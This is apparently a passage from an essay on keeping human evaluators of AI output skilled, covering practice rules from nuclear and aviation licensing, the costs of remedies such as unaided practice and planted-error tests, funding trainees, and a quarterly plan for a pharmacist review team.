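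Nobody knows how quickly evaluators of AI lose their skills. An organisation could estimate the rate for its own evaluators by retesting them after different lengths of time, but it would have to pool many people's results or leave long gaps between tests to detect such small changes.

### Practice rules for reactor operators and airline pilots

Some regulators already require people to stay in practice. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for nuclear power, under which a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every calendar quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Every operator also takes an operating test each year and practises specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

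A simpler rule applies to airline pilots, who may fly a type of aircraft only if they have made at least three take-offs and landings in that type in the previous 90 days.

Gan and Gan suggest that organisations that check AI's work borrow three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone below the minimum. The reactor minimum of 56 or 60 hours a quarter, about 11% of full-time work, is harder to carry over, because operators meet it by doing their normal job and nobody has shown that evaluators would need the same amount. Gan and Gan would set the minimum by how well people detect errors, because hours of attendance don't prove skill.

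Someone has to record whether people meet the minimum, whatever it is. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency could not determine how often pilots did so.

### What the remedies cost

A team of 12 pharmacists who each spend 20 hours a week evaluating a model's answers about drugs would earn a total of $624,000 a year at $50 an hour, the median rate advertised for this kind of work. The costs below are illustrative.

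| Remedy | Likely cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours a week without AI | $25,000 a year | Studies of pilots' recent practice |
| Tests with planted errors | $15,000 a year | Annual operating tests for reactor operators |
| An hour of simulated cases a month | $7,200 a year, plus writing the cases | A review of medical training |
| Tutoring by AI | Experts' time to check the tutor | Good for mathematics students, untested for detecting errors |
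| Two paid trainees | $73,000 a year, less the value of their work | Long use in the professions |
| A second independent check | Building and testing it | Gan and Gan's model |
| Accepting more false alarms | $625 per 1,000 good answers | Gan and Gan's model |
| Delaying the decision | Lost time | Safe if nothing proceeds in the meantime |

Practice without AI reduces a team's output by less than the hours suggest, because the team can use the labels produced during practice. If a pharmacist judges 20 answers an hour with AI and 12 without, two unaided hours produce 16 fewer labels, which is less than an hour's work with AI. However, it is difficult to make sure that people work unaided. In the first pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About 25% still did so after stricter warnings, so Shen and Tamkin switched to another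 recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

People could also stay in practice while using AI by recording their own verdict before they see the AI judge's. Jain and colleagues cite research in which prompts of this kind reduced over-reliance on AI. The only time this adds is the time people spend reaching their own verdict, which is the practice they need.

Planted errors serve as both test and practice if people find out afterwards what they missed. The table assumes 200 new cases a year, each taking half an hour to prepare, with each pharmacist judging 50 a quarter. Simulated cases let people meet rare errors more often than they would at work. Gan and Gan cite a review in which simulation combined with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. It is less certain whether simulation can teach the full variety of cases that routine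 work provides.

An AI tutor could explain missed errors to far more people than a senior expert could. In *First, Do No Harm*, Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) built one for student counsellors. They had a model play a novice counsellor who makes a specified ethical mistake, so they knew which mistake each conversation contained. In one example, a client says, "Sometimes I wonder if people would be better off without me," and the novice replies that the client's family surely loves them. The reply sounds kind, but it discourages the client from saying more and skips the assessment of suicide risk.

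The tutor has to find the harmful sentence, name the mistake and explain the danger. During training, Xu and colleagues rewarded the tutor for explanations that made a weaker model better at finding and classifying mistakes without giving away the answer. Counselling students who used the tutor felt more confident in all eight skills on the questionnaire. But the questionnaire didn't test whether they would catch more mistakes in new conversations without the tutor.

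Paid apprenticeships are the most expensive remedy in the table and the only one that adds new experts. The estimate assumes each trainee works 20 hours a week at $30 an hour and takes up two hours of a pharmacist's time. Trainees should judge real answers before they see a senior's verdict, because otherwise they may only learn to agree with it.

Three of the remedies make up for missing skill instead of building it. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the best checker catches 21.5% of errors when its main checker fails. Adding a second check that catches 44% of errors by itself would raise this to about 53%, if it makes different mistakes from the people and doesn't fail along with the main checker, as a similar AI judge might.

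Tolerating more false alarms has a similar effect. If that organisation lets its false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% during the failure, it catches 50.6% of errors. It also rejects 150 more of every 1,000 good answers, which take 12.5 hours to recheck at five minutes each. In training data, it may be cheaper to discard the rejected answers, though this could remove difficult but correct answers that the model needs to learn from.

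Delay is the safest choice for an organisation that can wait. A developer that doubts a judge's scores can stop using them as a reward and continue training on tasks with a reliable verifier, but a hospital that needs a diagnosis today can't wait for its staff to regain their skill.

### Who pays when trained evaluators can leave

Suppose an organisation spends $36,000 on a year of training for a pharmacist to become an evaluator, then saves $15,000 a year compared with hiring a trained evaluator at the market rate. If a quarter of trained people leave each year, they stay four years on average and save the organisation $60,000 each. If rivals hire away half of them each year, they stay an average of two years and save $30,000 each, so the organisation loses $6,000 on each person it trains. The training may still be worthwhile for the industry, because the pharmacist's next employer also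 benefits.

Trainees could pay for their training by accepting lower wages, as junior professionals often do. This is fair if the skill will be useful throughout a career. It is much less attractive if the job may disappear once models have learned the skill, and it excludes people who can't afford a year on low pay. The organisation could instead pay a bonus to those who stay, or ask those who leave early to repay part of the cost of their training. Repayment can trap people in bad jobs, so a bonus is better.

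A shared fund would deal with the problem more directly. If every developer that buys expert evaluation contributed in proportion to what it spends, those that hire other companies' trainees would already have helped pay for their training. A 1% levy on the $4 million a day that Mercor alone pays its contractors would raise nearly $15 million a year, enough for about 400 trainees at $36,000 each. Companies could set up the fund themselves, but each would be tempted to stay out, so a government might have to require contributions.

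There is also a case for public money. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that governments should treat the means of checking AI's work, including trusted data, as public goods and widen access to simulated practice. Governments could start small by funding shared practice cases, since any number of trainees can use the same one, though tests would still need unpublished cases.

Liability for errors would give organisations a reason to pay to keep their own evaluators skilled. In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organisation that has the middle checker and bears all the harm from its errors keeps enough skill to catch 50% of errors when the checker fails. If it bears only 30% of the harm, it keeps less skill and catches 23%. Customers could create a similar incentive by asking suppliers for their evaluators' unaided test results before signing a contract.

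### A plan for a feedback team

The team of 12 pharmacists could start with the following:

1. **Set a target.** Name the errors that matter most, such as missed drug interactions that could kill someone, and decide what share people must catch without AI and how many false alarms are acceptable.
2. **Test every quarter.** Give each pharmacist 50 new cases, half with a known error, and no AI. Score the AI judge alone on the same cases. Pool the team's results each quarter, and judge individuals on a full year's cases.
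3. **Keep two hours a week free of AI.** Include ordinary and unusual answers, and confirm that people worked unaided. The rest of the time, have them record a verdict before they see the judge's.
4. **Explain every miss.** Return results within days. An AI tutor can draft the explanations if a senior pharmacist checks a sample.
5. **Help people who fall below the target.** Pair them with a colleague until they pass a new test, without cutting their pay, so that nobody has a reason to cheat.
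6. **Train successors.** Take on two trainees, and look for other organisations to share the cost.
7. **Prepare for a failure of the judge.** Decide in advance who can stop the use of its scores, which work will wait, and how many more false alarms the team will accept. Rehearse this once a year.

The practice and tests in steps 2 and 3 would cost about $40,000 a year, or 6% of the team's pay. Two hours a week is only a first guess at how much practice people need. After a year, the team could randomly assign half the pharmacists to one hour of practice a week and half to three, then compare their unaided scores. With only 12 people the comparison would be imprecise, so running it jointly with other teams would be better.
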